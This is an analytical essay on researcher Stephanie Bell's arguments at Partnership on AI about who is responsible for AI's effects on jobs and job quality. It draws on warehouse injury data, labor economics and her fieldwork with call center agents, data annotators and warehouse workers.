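# Stephanie Bell on how AI developers and deployers should weigh harm to workers

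## The claim that AI's effects on jobs are chosen

Stephanie Bell is a researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work. She works at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups, labor organizations and universities. Bell earned a first degree in anthropology at the University of Chicago and a doctorate in politics at Oxford. For the doctorate she did ethnographic fieldwork with Equal Education, a student movement from a township outside Cape Town seeking to reform South Africa's public schools. She studied how people combine everyday expertise with technocratic knowledge to press for change in a democracy, according to The Fulcrum's *Q&A with Stephanie Bell on the rise of AI*. She later led projects on the future of work and on retraining at the consultancy McKinsey & Company, and joined PAI in 2020. Around the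 start of 2024 she took the newly created role of Chief Programs and Insights Officer, in charge of PAI's programs. JFF's *Stephanie Bell* (2025), a conference biography, and PAI's undated staff list, *Our Team*, both give that title.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded PAI in 2016, according to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*. Its aim was to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices on the field's hardest ethical issues, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2016). Companies still supply 53 percent of its revenue, and philanthropy supplies the rest, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Under the rules described in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, corporate gifts carry no earmarks, companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of board seats, and directors do not decide what a project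 finds. These rules make it hard for a funder to suppress a particular result, but they do less to prevent a general pull toward remedies that companies can adopt voluntarily. Such remedies make up a good part of what Bell has proposed at PAI. She has also called for stronger unions and heavier fines for breaking labor law, though, neither of which obviously benefits corporate donors.

Two terms recur in this work. Labor demand is how much work employers want to buy from a given group of workers at a given wage. Katya Klinova, then head of PAI's labor program, and the economist Anton Korinek explain in *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) that when labor demand falls, wages, employment or both fall. Job quality is how good a job is for the person who holds it, including its pay, safety, stress, autonomy, privacy, skill and meaning. Either can change without the other; for example, a warehouse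 may keep all its staff but make them work harder.

### The argument from choice

Bell states her view most directly in Partnership on AI's *What Workers Say About Workplace AI*, an interview she gave while finishing a study of call center agents in India, data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse staff in the United States. Some of these workers used the same AI products in different workplaces, and whether their experience was good or bad "often came down to managerial choices". She contrasts a manager who uses an AI assessment to coach a worker with one who uses it in the worker's performance evaluation. She also contrasts an employer who has the AI give workers extra information for a decision with one who hands the decision to the algorithm. She concludes that humans are "still in charge of all of the relevant decisions" about what to build and how and when to use it, and that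 the product is only the means by which those decisions reach workers.

Bell does not number her steps, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Workers using the same AI tool fare well or badly according to what managers do with it.
2. The people who decide are identifiable: executives, managers and AI developers.
3. Those people have workable alternatives that would harm workers less and still serve the business.
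4. Someone who does harm while a workable alternative is open answers for that harm.

If all four hold, executives, managers and developers are responsible for what AI does to workers. *AI and Shared Prosperity* points out that if those who build or buy AI are instead free to disrupt labor markets, workers bear the whole burden of adjustment, because they must absorb their losses and keep retraining to stay employable.

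Partnership on AI has since taken up the claim as an institution. Its *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* (2026) says that whether tools free up workers' time or degrade their jobs often depends on deliberate choices in deployment. Its *AI is Reshaping our Jobs* (2025) criticizes company leaders for often basing those choices only on what a tool can do and leaving workers out.

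The workplace comparison is fairly persuasive evidence that managers' choices affect job quality. The tool was roughly the same in each workplace while management differed, so the tool alone cannot explain why one group was content and another miserable. But interviews and diaries cannot rule out other differences between the workplaces, such as a smaller budget or a weaker local job market, and Bell's "often" allows for cases where management mattered little.

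The contrast between coaching and scoring is not evidence about the number of jobs. A call center that uses its software for gentle coaching may still need fewer agents next year than it does now.

In the same interview, Bell also reports that jobs in all three industries were changing in the same direction, which fits poorly with the idea that the changes were freely chosen. Annotators who had once drawn the boxes around stop signs themselves, and took some pride in it, were now correcting an algorithm's output. Warehouse staff who used to roam the building and see how it worked now stood at one station while robots brought them goods. Call center agents who had decided for themselves how to calm an angry customer now followed a script in real time. Bell blames the combination of AI and managerial decisions. But when managers in three industries on three continents make similar decisions,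 it is reasonable to suspect a common pressure behind them, and her argument needs an account of that pressure.

It is even harder to hold anyone responsible for the total number of jobs. Klinova explained why at a 2021 webinar, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, has transcribed as *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. A firm that installs a new system hires or fires its own people. It also changes what it orders from suppliers, who hire or fire in turn, and if its prices fall, customers spend the savings elsewhere and create work there. The discussant, New York University economist Robert Seamans, cited research by David Autor and Anna Salomons on past rises in productivity. They found that the direct effect on labor was negative but the net effect was positive, because gains among suppliers and in final demand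 outweighed the losses. Executives choose only the direct effect. They are still responsible for it, since a new job in one town is little comfort to a person who lost one in another, but it is only part of "AI's effect on employment".

It is hard to tell how far employers chose the layoffs of 2026 and how far AI made them necessary. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) reports that US employers named AI as the leading reason for job cuts in every month of the year so far. They attributed more than 100,000 layoffs to it through June, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Some observers see a real shift in what AI can do, in which case the cuts may spread to firms that would rather not make them. Others call it "AI-washing" and say companies are using AI as cover for correcting pandemic overhiring. If they are right, Bell's case is stronger, because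 executives made an ordinary business decision and attributed it to AI. Aggregate figures will not settle the question soon. Columbia SIPA (2026) found that AI's effect on workers is uneven and often invisible in aggregate data, and that the gap between how widely employers deploy AI and how much it transforms work is growing.

### What competition leaves open

Suppose two call center companies bid for the same contract. One replaces a third of its agents with AI and cuts its price. If the other keeps its agents, it loses the contract and the agents lose their jobs anyway. Its managers still make a choice, but it would be odd to hold them responsible for the job losses.

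People at PAI grant much of this. Klinova wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that many powerful factors push AI toward replacing labor rather than complementing it. PAI's 2023 Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity, which Bell helped write, make a similar concession. PAI's *Learn About the Guidelines* states that "many societal factors outside of direct control" of AI developers help determine which benefits and harms come about. For example, PAI's *Step 2* explains that a tool may raise workers' output per hour without raising their pay, because pay also depends on market competition and workers' bargaining power.

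At the GovAI webinar, Klinova gave the example of self-order kiosks. Once companies had invested in kiosks for fast food restaurants in the United States, installing them anywhere else cost so little that low wages did not protect workers. The kiosks appeared in South Africa, where unemployment was 29 percent even before COVID. A restaurant manager there had a nominal choice, but the decision that mattered was made earlier, when firms elsewhere developed the machine for a high-wage market. The example supports Bell's claim that somebody chose, and it shifts responsibility from the manager toward the developer.

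Bell partly answers the competition objection. In the same talk, she argued that research breakthroughs drive much of AI development, and that companies then go looking for uses. Many of the uses they find automate a task without raising productivity. A firm that buys such a product gains little over its rivals, so it would lose little by choosing differently. She attributed many of these bad choices to companies not talking to the people who do the work. She also pointed to large institutional investors. A fund that owns shares across the economy has reason to care about a healthy labor market, since automation that profits one company can hurt others in the same portfolio.

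This works where harming workers brings no real saving. Where replacing people is plainly cheaper, better information will not help, and a single firm may have to follow its competitors, so the remedy has to bind all firms at once. Bell accepts this when she asks for stricter labor law and for changes to the tax and research incentives that favor automation. But that adds legislators and, less directly, voters to the people whose choices matter. By July 2026 Partnership on AI was attributing the outcome to the choices of civil society, labor, industry and policymakers around the world. That is probably true, but it weakens the claim that the people responsible are identifiable, because it is hard to hold anyone in particular responsible for a result that so many people chose.

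### Preventing harm and paying for it afterward

Bell would rather prevent AI's harm to workers than follow the common proposal to let the technology develop as it will and compensate the losers from the gains. In 2023, she told The Fulcrum that charities working on poverty should get involved before AI's effects arrive, while they can still work with companies to stop the harm. Otherwise, they would be left providing services to people after the damage.

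One reason for this preference is that many of the harms Bell lists, such as injuries, stress and lost autonomy or dignity, are not losses of income, and a later payment does not undo them. Another is that retraining has limits. Klinova told the GovAI audience that retraining people for good jobs is a losing battle if the number of those jobs keeps falling. The gains from AI also tend to collect in a few countries, and there is no mechanism for sharing them with workers elsewhere. The last reason is political, and it came up when Korinek, the event's host and a senior adviser to the PAI initiative, asked about the far future.

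Korinek described a world in which machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, and wages would be too low to live on. He asked how a program that uses work to spread prosperity fits with the prospect that there may be no work.

Klinova answered that work will remain the main source of income for most of humanity in the meantime, and that society has to get through this period before it can get any further. If good jobs vanish too fast, she argued, social discontent could halt technological progress. Society therefore has to introduce the technology no faster than it builds institutions that can redistribute income. Eventually it may have to separate people's prosperity and dignity from employment, but nobody yet knows how to do that painlessly and worldwide. She noted that even the boldest basic income proposals offer only about $10,000 to $13,000 a year.

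Bell agreed. Drawing on her earlier work on democratic theory and trust between social groups, she said it was more likely that advocates would persuade some of the companies that matter to give up a very small part of their profit than that any country, let alone a group of countries, would introduce large-scale redistribution. She was not optimistic about redistribution as a near-term solution because it needs functioning democratic governments, and many governments were backsliding.

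Both replies concern the transition, so neither covers what a company should do at the end point Korinek described, where no AI system that complements workers is worth building because a machine alone is always cheaper. Bell's forecast also only compares two possibilities, and both could fail to happen.

Five years later, there is little sign of firms giving up profit for workers' sake. Partnership on AI's June 2026 post draws on only two employer case studies, a small number beside 100,000 layoffs. Google and Anthropic have both published recommendations for preparing the US workforce. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, Google's recommendations endorsed eight bipartisan bills, including one to collect better labor market data and another to encourage AI training through tax credits. Those are requests to government, and they cost the company little. The companies are at least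 taking part in the discussion, since OpenAI's chief economist and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind sit on the steering committee for the new labor project Partnership on AI set up in 2026.

Governments have talked about redistribution more than Bell's forecast might suggest, but have enacted little of it. In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling the state to explore severance standards, worker ownership and "universal basic capital", according to ZNetwork's opinion piece *AI populism could redeem the AI transition* (2026). The order only calls for exploring these policies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI tax. Opposition to redistribution is firm. A July 2026 commentary listed on *The jobless AI future is still a long way off*, from the conservative think tank AEI, describes promises of vast work-free benefits as somewhere between a distant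 vision and the latest plan to expand a bloated welfare state.

PAI's own position has changed. In July 2026, it and the Windfall Trust, its partner on the scenarios, brought 46 people to Washington from AI labs, unions, civil society and international bodies. About a third were from industry. They considered two scenarios for 2030, one with gradual disruption and one in which jobs disappear faster than new ones arise. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger support in the US discussions included taxing AI-generated wealth and building toward universal government services that do not depend on having a job. Participants could not agree on how to tax that wealth, and some resisted government ownership stakes in AI companies. Many doubted that their proposals were large enough for the fast scenario.

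On balance, Bell's pessimism about redistribution has held up so far, but there is still no good example to support her modest optimism about companies. The case for prevention therefore looks weaker than it seemed in 2021. The economist Daron Acemoglu also wants to redirect AI toward helping workers, and a critic of his argued in Boston Review that climate policy needs both mitigation and adaptation, while a plan to steer AI is only mitigation and leaves open what happens if the steering fails. This objection also applies to Bell, since she and PAI modeled their proposed corporate commitments on carbon targets.

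### Inequality and weakened democracy

Two years after the webinar, Bell and Korinek (2023) extended the argument to politics in *AI's Economic Peril*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy* that describes a feedback loop. AI lowers the value of human labor while a small group collects the gains, so inequality rises. High inequality then damages democracy. Their summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024), lists the channels as elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. A weakened democracy is less able to pass policies that would limit inequality, so inequality rises again. A sudden shock, such as AI displacing workers on a large scale, could speed up the cycle and leave society settled in a new state, with much wider income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens. This danger is separate from deepfakes and misinformation, the more familiar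 AI threats to democracy.

The loop supports Bell's preference for prevention better than her 2021 remark did, because compensation after the fact relies on the institutions that job losses would have damaged. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* similarly argues that by the time people need basic income or the windfall profits that AI companies have pledged to share, those who control the AI economy may hold too much power. Other work suggests the damage can begin before mass unemployment. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that AI's demand for computing has already concentrated capital and increased the technology sector's interest in capturing its regulators.

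Yet most of the preventive measures also need a working democracy. Bell and Korinek want governments to attach conditions to research funding, promote collective bargaining, stop the tax code from favoring machines over people, and use antitrust law against concentrated power. A legislature too weak to tax AI companies will probably be too weak to break them up. The loop between inequality and weakened democracy is therefore a strong reason to act early, whichever policy one favors, but a weaker reason to prefer steering AI over sharing its proceeds. Bell and Korinek note that the loop also runs in the other direction, since reforms that strengthen democracy can reduce inequality, which strengthens democracy further. Their proposals therefore include public campaign financing and participatory budgeting, in which citizens decide how to spend part of a public budget.

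Bell and Korinek want to steer AI toward working with people in the short term, and they support redistribution in the longer term, when governments would distribute the surplus AI generates. If AI does bring lasting unemployment, they write, policymakers should avoid making social services conditional on work and may need other ways to give people an income. This fits what Bell said in 2021, when her doubts concerned the near term. The sequence assumes enough time between the two stages to build the institutions the later one requires. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI (2024)*, which cites their essay, warns that advanced AI could change the economy faster than social and political institutions can adapt. In that case, governments would have to steer the technology and replace lost incomes at the same time.

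## Telling AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them

Developers and employers need to be able to recognize AI that works with people before they can act on Bell's preference for it. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) offers a test borrowed from economics. An AI system complements a group of workers if one can reasonably expect demand for their labor to rise when the system gets cheaper to use, and substitutes for them if demand is likely to fall.

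The test concerns how much work employers want to buy, so a tool that people enjoy using can still be a substitute. It also applies to one group of workers at a time. The word processor moved typing from typists to managers, which was bad for typists regardless of its effect on managers. *AI and Shared Prosperity* gives the example of customer service chatbots, which displace agents, many of them in the United States, India and the Philippines, and create work for software engineers and salespeople. Most of the new jobs require a degree, and there are probably fewer of them than the jobs lost, because one chatbot company can serve many clients.

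### Why "augmenting" is a weaker word

Companies often say that a product augments workers, which usually means that each worker produces more per hour. But output per hour also rises when people work harder. The Guidelines therefore distinguish tools that let workers produce more with the same effort from tools that let managers extract more effort. If the gain comes mainly from harder work, it does not count as a benefit. Partnership on AI complains that "labor-augmenting" has become a loose marketing term used to present workplace surveillance as help for workers. Klinova had similarly complained at the 2021 webinar that anybody could claim the label, including firms whose products tracked workers' movements and kept them from taking an extra break.

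Bell went further at the same GovAI event, saying that many so-called augmentation technologies were "a new-fangled Taylorism or Fordism". Around 1900, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor timed each motion of a job so that managers could prescribe the fastest way to do it. Henry Ford's assembly line then set the pace of work mechanically. Bell argued that AI lets managers apply this old management style much more aggressively. As evidence, she said that injury rates were much higher in Amazon warehouses with AI-enabled robots than in those without. She attributed this to work so intense that people were badly hurting themselves through repetitive strain, not to robots running people over.

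### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Bell's claim closely matches Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), though she named no source. Reveal, an investigative news outlet, obtained internal Amazon records with weekly injury data from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Among the most common type of warehouse, which ships small and medium-sized items, the serious injury rate was more than 50 percent higher at sites with robots. Pickers at those sites were spared the walking, but they had to grab and scan as many as 400 items an hour, up from about 100. The gap was similar in 2019 according to a union-backed count cited in OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. Robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54 percent more than sites without robots.

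The results of newer research are more mixed. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40 percent fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots but 77 percent more non-severe ones, and they attributed at least part of the increase to the faster pace. Much of the apparent conflict with Reveal's findings may come from different definitions. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or restricted what the person could do at work. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), the newer study counted injuries as severe if they made people miss work, while sprains and strains that put someone on light duty were non-severe.

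*Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of federal data by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, counts 29,070 light-duty cases at Amazon in 2024 and 7,624 cases in which someone missed work. A measure that adds the two together mostly tracks light-duty cases, so robots could prevent broken bones and falls and still push Reveal's measure up.

Amazon disputes even this. Its data for 2022 show lower rates of both recordable injuries overall and injuries that caused lost working time at sites with robots. Amazon also reports that the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses fell by 39 percent over the six years to 2025. The union coalition points out that Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Neither the 39 percent fall nor the coalition's comparison separates sites with robots from sites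 without them, so they do little to settle Bell's claim.

Her claim fairly described the data available in 2021, provided that "injury" includes cases that lead to light duty, but it is now too sweeping as a general statement about robots. Her explanation has held up better. Strategic Organizing Center recounts a Senate investigation that found injuries at Amazon fell sharply in 2020, after the company eased production pressure to make room for COVID precautions. An internal team recommended easing that pressure to reduce injuries, but Amazon's leaders mostly refused because they did not want to slow production. Reveal describes a trial in which robotic warehouses reduced injuries by rotating workers between jobs to relieve the strain. Half the trial sites suspended the rotation during the week of Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. The robots stayed in place throughout, so much of the danger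 came from the pace, which managers set. Amazon could have used the robots to spare workers the walking without raising the quota so far.

### How a useful tool can cost jobs

A tool can reduce employment even if it puts no extra strain on anyone. Klinova and Korinek explain that the effect on employment depends on whether the firm cuts its prices and how much more customers buy in response.

The following example is the writer's own, not Bell's or PAI's. An industry employs 100 workers, and a new tool makes each of them 25 percent more productive. Each unit of output then needs 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the labor it needed before, which is 20 percent less. Suppose that labor is the only cost, that wages stay the same and that competition forces the price down by the full 20 percent. The number of workers the industry now needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage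 by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If that elasticity is constant, then:

workers needed = 100 × 0.8 × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 12 percent, which is too little to make up for the labor saved, and the industry needs only about 89 workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 40 percent and the industry needs about 112. But if firms keep half the saving and cut the price by only 10 percent, sales rise by about 17 percent even with the higher elasticity, and the industry needs only about 94 workers.

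| Fall in price | Workers needed, elasticity 0.5 | Workers needed, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 89 | 112 |
| 10 percent | 84 | 94 |
| None | 80 | 80 |

The tool is the same in every cell of the table. As it gets cheaper, more firms adopt it, and labor demand rises or falls depending on the market they sell in. The tool complements workers where firms compete hard on price and customers buy much more of the product as its price falls, and it substitutes for workers where either condition fails. If the price fell by only 10 percent, elasticity would have to exceed about 2.1 for the industry to need more workers than it started with.

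Groceries are a realistic case of weak demand. *AI and Shared Prosperity* predicts that driverless delivery would lead households to order more deliveries but hardly any more food, because people can only eat so much. The table also leaves out the jobs created when customers spend the money they save on other things. The Guidelines take these jobs into account but warn about "so-so" technologies, which replace people while raising productivity too little to generate much new spending.

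This is awkward for advice aimed at developers, because a company cannot tell from its product alone whether it complements workers, and the answer may differ among the industries it sells to. The company would have to study its customers' markets, including how much competition they face, and keep checking as those markets change.

### Core tasks and chores

The Guidelines also distinguish between core and non-core tasks, a distinction that is easier to apply before a product is finished. Core tasks define a job and give workers pride, while non-core tasks are the chores around them. Partnership on AI recommends tools that help people do their core tasks better or that remove chores they dislike. It bases this recommendation partly on what frontline workers told its researchers. Tools that help with core tasks include coaching tools and software that informs a worker's decision without prescribing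 it.

The distinction matters because of job satisfaction and skill. When a machine takes over the central part of a job, people who see that job as part of who they are lose satisfaction as well as a task. The employer can also then hire people with less training, who have less bargaining power and no longer get the practice they would need to move up to the next job.

The rule has exceptions. Automating a core task may be good if the task is dangerous and nobody can make it safe. Removing the easy parts of a job can also make the job worse. If a call center's software handles all the simple, friendly requests, its agents spend the whole day with difficult or angry customers. Those calls may all be core work, but the agents no longer get easy ones that give them a rest.

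The distinction also doesn't show how many people will keep their jobs. The tool in the example above might help all 100 workers with the part of the job they love and still make 11 of them redundant. A developer therefore has to ask both whether a tool affects core tasks, which mainly bears on job quality, and whether it complements or substitutes for workers, which bears on the demand for labor.

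An engineer who has to write up site inspections may see drafting as a chore, so an AI assistant that turns notes into a finished draft removes a non-core task. But a speechwriter may see drafting as the craft itself. If the assistant writes the draft and the speechwriter corrects it, the job has changed from writing to checking, even if the pay is the same and the speeches are as good. Junior speechwriters also lose the practice that teaches them to recognize a bad draft.

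This case shows a difficulty in PAI's method, which flags a system that eliminates more than 10 percent of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output. A task that matters little to the output may still matter a lot to the worker. An employer might reasonably say that drafting counts for little because the ideas and the final edit account for most of a speech's value. The speechwriter would say that drafting was the reason to take the job, and only the speechwriter can tell a developer which task they take pride in.

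A developer could respond by letting users choose how the product helps them. It could write drafts for the engineer, and for the speechwriter it could look up facts and comment on a draft the speechwriter has written. This design is sensible and costs little, but its value depends on the employer. If managers expect three speeches a day because the AI can draft three, the speechwriter has no practical way to decline its drafts.

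### Seamans's objection and Bell's reply

At the webinar, Robert Seamans said that whether a technology displaces labor or augments it becomes clear only afterwards, which makes it hard to base policy on the distinction. He therefore saw no sense in taxing particular technologies on the expectation that they will replace workers, and he worried about the distortions such a tax would cause. A tax based on a bad forecast could discourage investment in a tool that would have created jobs. He also thought that falling union membership, rising inequality and growing industry concentration were more urgent than any policy specific to AI.

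Klinova had already granted much of this in her talk. She said that early research can lead to many different products, and that employers use the same product in different ways. In response, PAI borrowed an approach from carbon targets and looked for rough indicators that a company could measure.

Seamans's objection is strong against a tax, which needs a line that officials can apply to every firm and defend in court. It is weaker against the advice to prefer AI that complements workers. A developer choosing between two designs only needs a rough idea of which is more likely to reduce the demand for labor. Sometimes that is fairly obvious, as with a fast food kiosk that will probably reduce the need for people to take orders. Seamans preferred voluntary principles, which government would bring firms, workers and customers together to agree on. Firms that adopted them would still have to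 make the kind of forecast he distrusts, but a mistaken forecast by one firm does less damage than one written into the tax code.

Bell agreed with him about an AI-specific tax. She said many of the problems AI causes also come from other technologies, so broader measures would be better, and she suggested three.

The first was to stop the tax system from favoring equipment over people. In the United States, firms can cut their taxes by writing off equipment aggressively, but they pay payroll tax on wages. A machine can therefore be cheaper after tax even when a person would do the job equally well at the same pre-tax cost. Taxing the two more equally would remove that advantage without requiring officials to decide which machines replace workers. Seamans singled out this point as very important.

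Bell's second proposal was to measure the success of AI research by what people and machines achieve together. Much of the research aims instead at human parity, meaning that a system does a task as well as a person working alone. Governments could use the new measures when they steer research. This would probably change what researchers try to build, but it gives less control over what happens later, since a system that works well with a person may improve until an employer no longer wants to pay for the person.

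The third was stricter labor law, or heavier fines for breaking existing law, to protect workers from injury and exploitation and safeguard their wages and hours. This fits the Amazon case well. Reveal reports that Amazon paid a $7,000 fine after a 2015 inspection found more than two dozen unrecorded injuries at a New Jersey warehouse. No company of Amazon's size would slow down a warehouse to avoid a fine that small. A large enough fine would make a dangerous quota expensive, whether software or a supervisor enforced it.

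These proposals largely avoid Seamans's objection because they do not depend on sorting technologies into good and bad. They also conflict slightly, since stronger labor protection can make people more expensive to employ, which gives firms another reason to automate. Labor protection would therefore work better with the tax change than alone. None of the three proposals guarantees that a particular AI system will complement workers.

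Seamans then asked whether government should buy only from firms that adopt PAI's framework. Klinova welcomed the idea, which would use public money to reward better products. But purchasing officials would again need a way to check a vendor's claim that its technology helps workers.

### What has happened to jobs

When Seamans spoke in 2021, early evidence suggested that firms were using AI more to assist people than to replace them. He and James Bessen had surveyed AI startups about the purpose of their products. Most said they wanted to improve predictions or decisions, help customers manage data, or provide new capabilities. Automating routine tasks and reducing labor costs were not among the most common answers. But these were sellers describing their own goals, and a tool that improves decisions can still reduce the number of people needed to make them.

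Seamans also presented work with Edward Felten and Manav Raj that scored occupations by their exposure to AI and followed them over ten years. Among high-income occupations, jobs and wages grew faster in those more exposed to AI, while among low-income occupations, jobs grew more slowly in those more exposed. These results suggested that AI was helping people who were already well paid and widening inequality.

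Generative AI may have changed that pattern. *AI and the Future of Work* (De Leon, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Columbia, brings together several recent studies. In one, Dominski and Lee (2025) linked occupations' exposure to AI with US labor data and found that higher exposure was associated with lower employment and with changes in how intensely people work, particularly among younger and college-educated workers. An analysis of US job postings in Harvard Business Review (2026) found that demand for routine administrative roles had fallen by 13 percent since the release of ChatGPT, while demand for analytical and creative roles had grown by 20 percent.

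De Leon and colleagues conclude that AI is reshaping tasks rather than eliminating whole jobs. The posting figures are compatible with that, but the employment result is less reassuring, because employers can cut the number of people in an occupation without abolishing it. Neither result proves that AI was the cause. Exposed occupations may have shrunk for other reasons, such as employers correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. Postings also count only advertised vacancies, so we can't tell from them whether a clerk who lost an administrative job got one of the new analytical ones.

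The UC Berkeley Labor Center (2026) found that AI led to more intense work, monitoring or partial automation for entry-level workers more often than it led to outright job loss. These effects are close to what Bell warned about in 2021, and employment figures alone would leave out much of the harm.

There is less evidence on how much people use AI to assist with their work rather than to do it for them. De Leon and colleagues surveyed a non-representative sample of just over 80 workers. Of these, 46 percent said that AI and automation had somewhat decreased their workload, and 17 percent said that AI had significantly increased it. In more than 40 interviews with workers in healthcare, media, entertainment and education, some said they saved time, and others said they had extra work because they had to check the output and correct errors. Most survey respondents thought AI could automate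 between 40 and 60 percent of their daily work. If they are right, the mild effects they reported may not last.

Employers have also gained little from AI so far. Companies surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated that it raised their productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. Gains that small leave little room for price cuts, so lower prices have probably not created many jobs to offset those that AI removes. This gives some support to Bell's preference for tools that greatly raise productivity over tools that merely replace a person with a machine.

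Her approach has more trouble accounting for the evidence on young workers. Many chores in a senior job are the core tasks of a junior one. When a senior lawyer hands document review to an AI system, she gets rid of a tedious task, but the firm may then hire fewer of the junior lawyers who used to do it. The system would pass PAI's test for the senior lawyer and fail it for the junior, who may not work there yet and so has nobody to object to. The Guidelines partly address this by listing lost apprenticeships as a risk and recommending that companies consult potential new entrants as well as current staff. A developer who asks only a tool's current users which tasks they would like to lose could follow their wishes and still keep new people from entering the profession.

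## What frontline workers know and how much say they should have

Much of PAI's advice about core tasks and chores comes from fieldwork that Bell did between November 2021 and March 2022 and reported in *AI and Job Quality* (Bell 2022). She studied 78 people in three industries who used AI at work. All of them kept text, voice or video diaries, and she interviewed 47 of them over Zoom because the pandemic ruled out visits. She asked how the tools had changed their work, what they thought of the changes, and how much influence they had or wanted over them.

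| Group | Kept diaries | Also interviewed | Recruited through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agents, India | 20 | 11 | Professional recruiter |
| Data annotators, sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 28 | Their employer |
| Warehouse workers, United States | 17 | 8 | Professional recruiter |

In India and the United States, Bell's team chose participants to match the demographics of each occupation. The team considered recruiting through unions but decided against it, because union activists may know more about workplace technology than their colleagues do and because the occupations it studied in India and Africa have few or no unions. Only four of the 78 participants belonged to a union, all in the United States.

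The annotators' employer had built the software they used and wanted to know what they thought of it. Bell tried to limit the company's involvement. It forwarded her invitation to personal email addresses, the annotators took part in their own time on their own devices, and the company received only general themes.

### How the three jobs changed

In the Indian call centers, software monitored calls and prompted agents to slow down, speak more quietly or greet the customer according to the script. It also picked out keywords and suggested what the customer's problem might be. Some employers let agents ignore this advice and others didn't, but agents in both groups recalled times when the software was wrong. Agents whose performance scores depended on compliance had to express sympathy in a standard form, even when they could tell it wasn't working.

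The annotators label images and video for training AI models. They used to trace every contour of an object by hand, sometimes through hundreds of video frames in which it barely moved. With the new software, they marked an object's outermost corners and the program drew the rest, or they outlined it once and the program predicted its outline in later frames. Some who had thought of the old work as a craft described the new work as "fixing" or "cleaning" the machine's output.

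In warehouses with robots, workers stayed at a station no more than 10 feet by 10 feet instead of walking 10 or 20 miles in a shift. Several told Bell that they felt like robots themselves. The buildings could be as large as seven New York City blocks, so staying in one place left workers fewer chances to suggest improvements to the whole operation.

### What workers liked and what it cost them

Bell told Partnership on AI that she was most surprised by how beneficial many workers found the tools. Workers often brought this up without being asked. Call center agents liked software that logged caller details for them because it put less strain on their eyes and wrists. A strong majority of the annotators preferred the new software to working by hand because it was faster and less tedious, and some felt less tired at the end of a shift. Many warehouse workers took pride in making fewer mistakes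 now that a scanner warned them about a wrong label or location.

The same people also described drawbacks. When the annotation software got an outline wrong, the annotator had to wait for it to finish and then look for the errors, which many found worse than doing the whole task by hand. They had expected something sold as "artificial intelligence" to be more accurate than they were. Some warehouse workers missed the exercise, and others worried about injuries from repetitive movement. People at all three sites largely agreed that their work had become less intellectually demanding. Many welcomed that, but many others would have preferred more of a challenge.

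One American warehouse worker said that software timed her from the moment she clocked in, including when she fetched water or used the bathroom, and showed her whether she was on pace. Her employer commonly fired people who fell behind, so she and some of her colleagues gave up safe lifting techniques to save time. Her account shows how a target can lead to an injury, which the injury rates in Amazon's warehouses cannot show on their own.

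### How much the study can establish

A study of this kind is good at finding harms and benefits that a manager or survey designer would not think to ask about. It can also show how they come about, but not how common they are. Bell mostly writes that "many" or "a number of" workers held a view, and even exact counts from 17 warehouse workers would be weak evidence about the 1.8 million people in the US industry. Participants also compared their current job with their memory of an earlier one, or with a different workplace, so the study cannot isolate the software's effects.

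The annotators' accounts need particular caution because annotators make up more than half of the sample. Their employer had asked them to test its software and did not hold them to the strict targets that colleagues on client work had to meet. Most also gave their interviews in small groups of colleagues, where it may be harder to complain. Their enthusiasm shows that people can like such a tool when they have time to use it properly and developers who listen to them, but annotators on tight client deadlines might have felt differently.

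Bell acknowledges that no ideal set of sites existed. She studied only tools that workers could observe directly, which excludes software that screens job applicants. She did not interview informal workers, who make up 60 percent of the world's workforce, and she called for more research on them and on the costs and benefits of her recommendations to business. The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT. Bell argued at the time that fully automating these jobs could take years, decades or a whole career, so nobody should dismiss worse work in the meantime as a brief inconvenience. Employers now attribute so many layoffs to AI that it is less safe to assume the transition will take that long. People doing these jobs today may worry more about keeping them than about how interesting they are.

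### Three reasons to give workers a say

Bell calls bringing in workers' perspectives "both a moral and pragmatic imperative". She gives three reasons, which support giving workers different amounts of power.

At the GovAI webinar, Bell said that workers are experts in their own roles, whatever their wage or formal training, and that managers are a poor substitute because they may misjudge what workers need. In her study, several call center agents wanted software that would warn them before an angry customer came on the line or help them calm the person down. An annotator suggested setting aside the images the software had got wrong, so that people could correct them in one batch instead of switching back and forth. The annotator had never mentioned this to a manager or developer, because the job was to make the tool more effective and this seemed separate.

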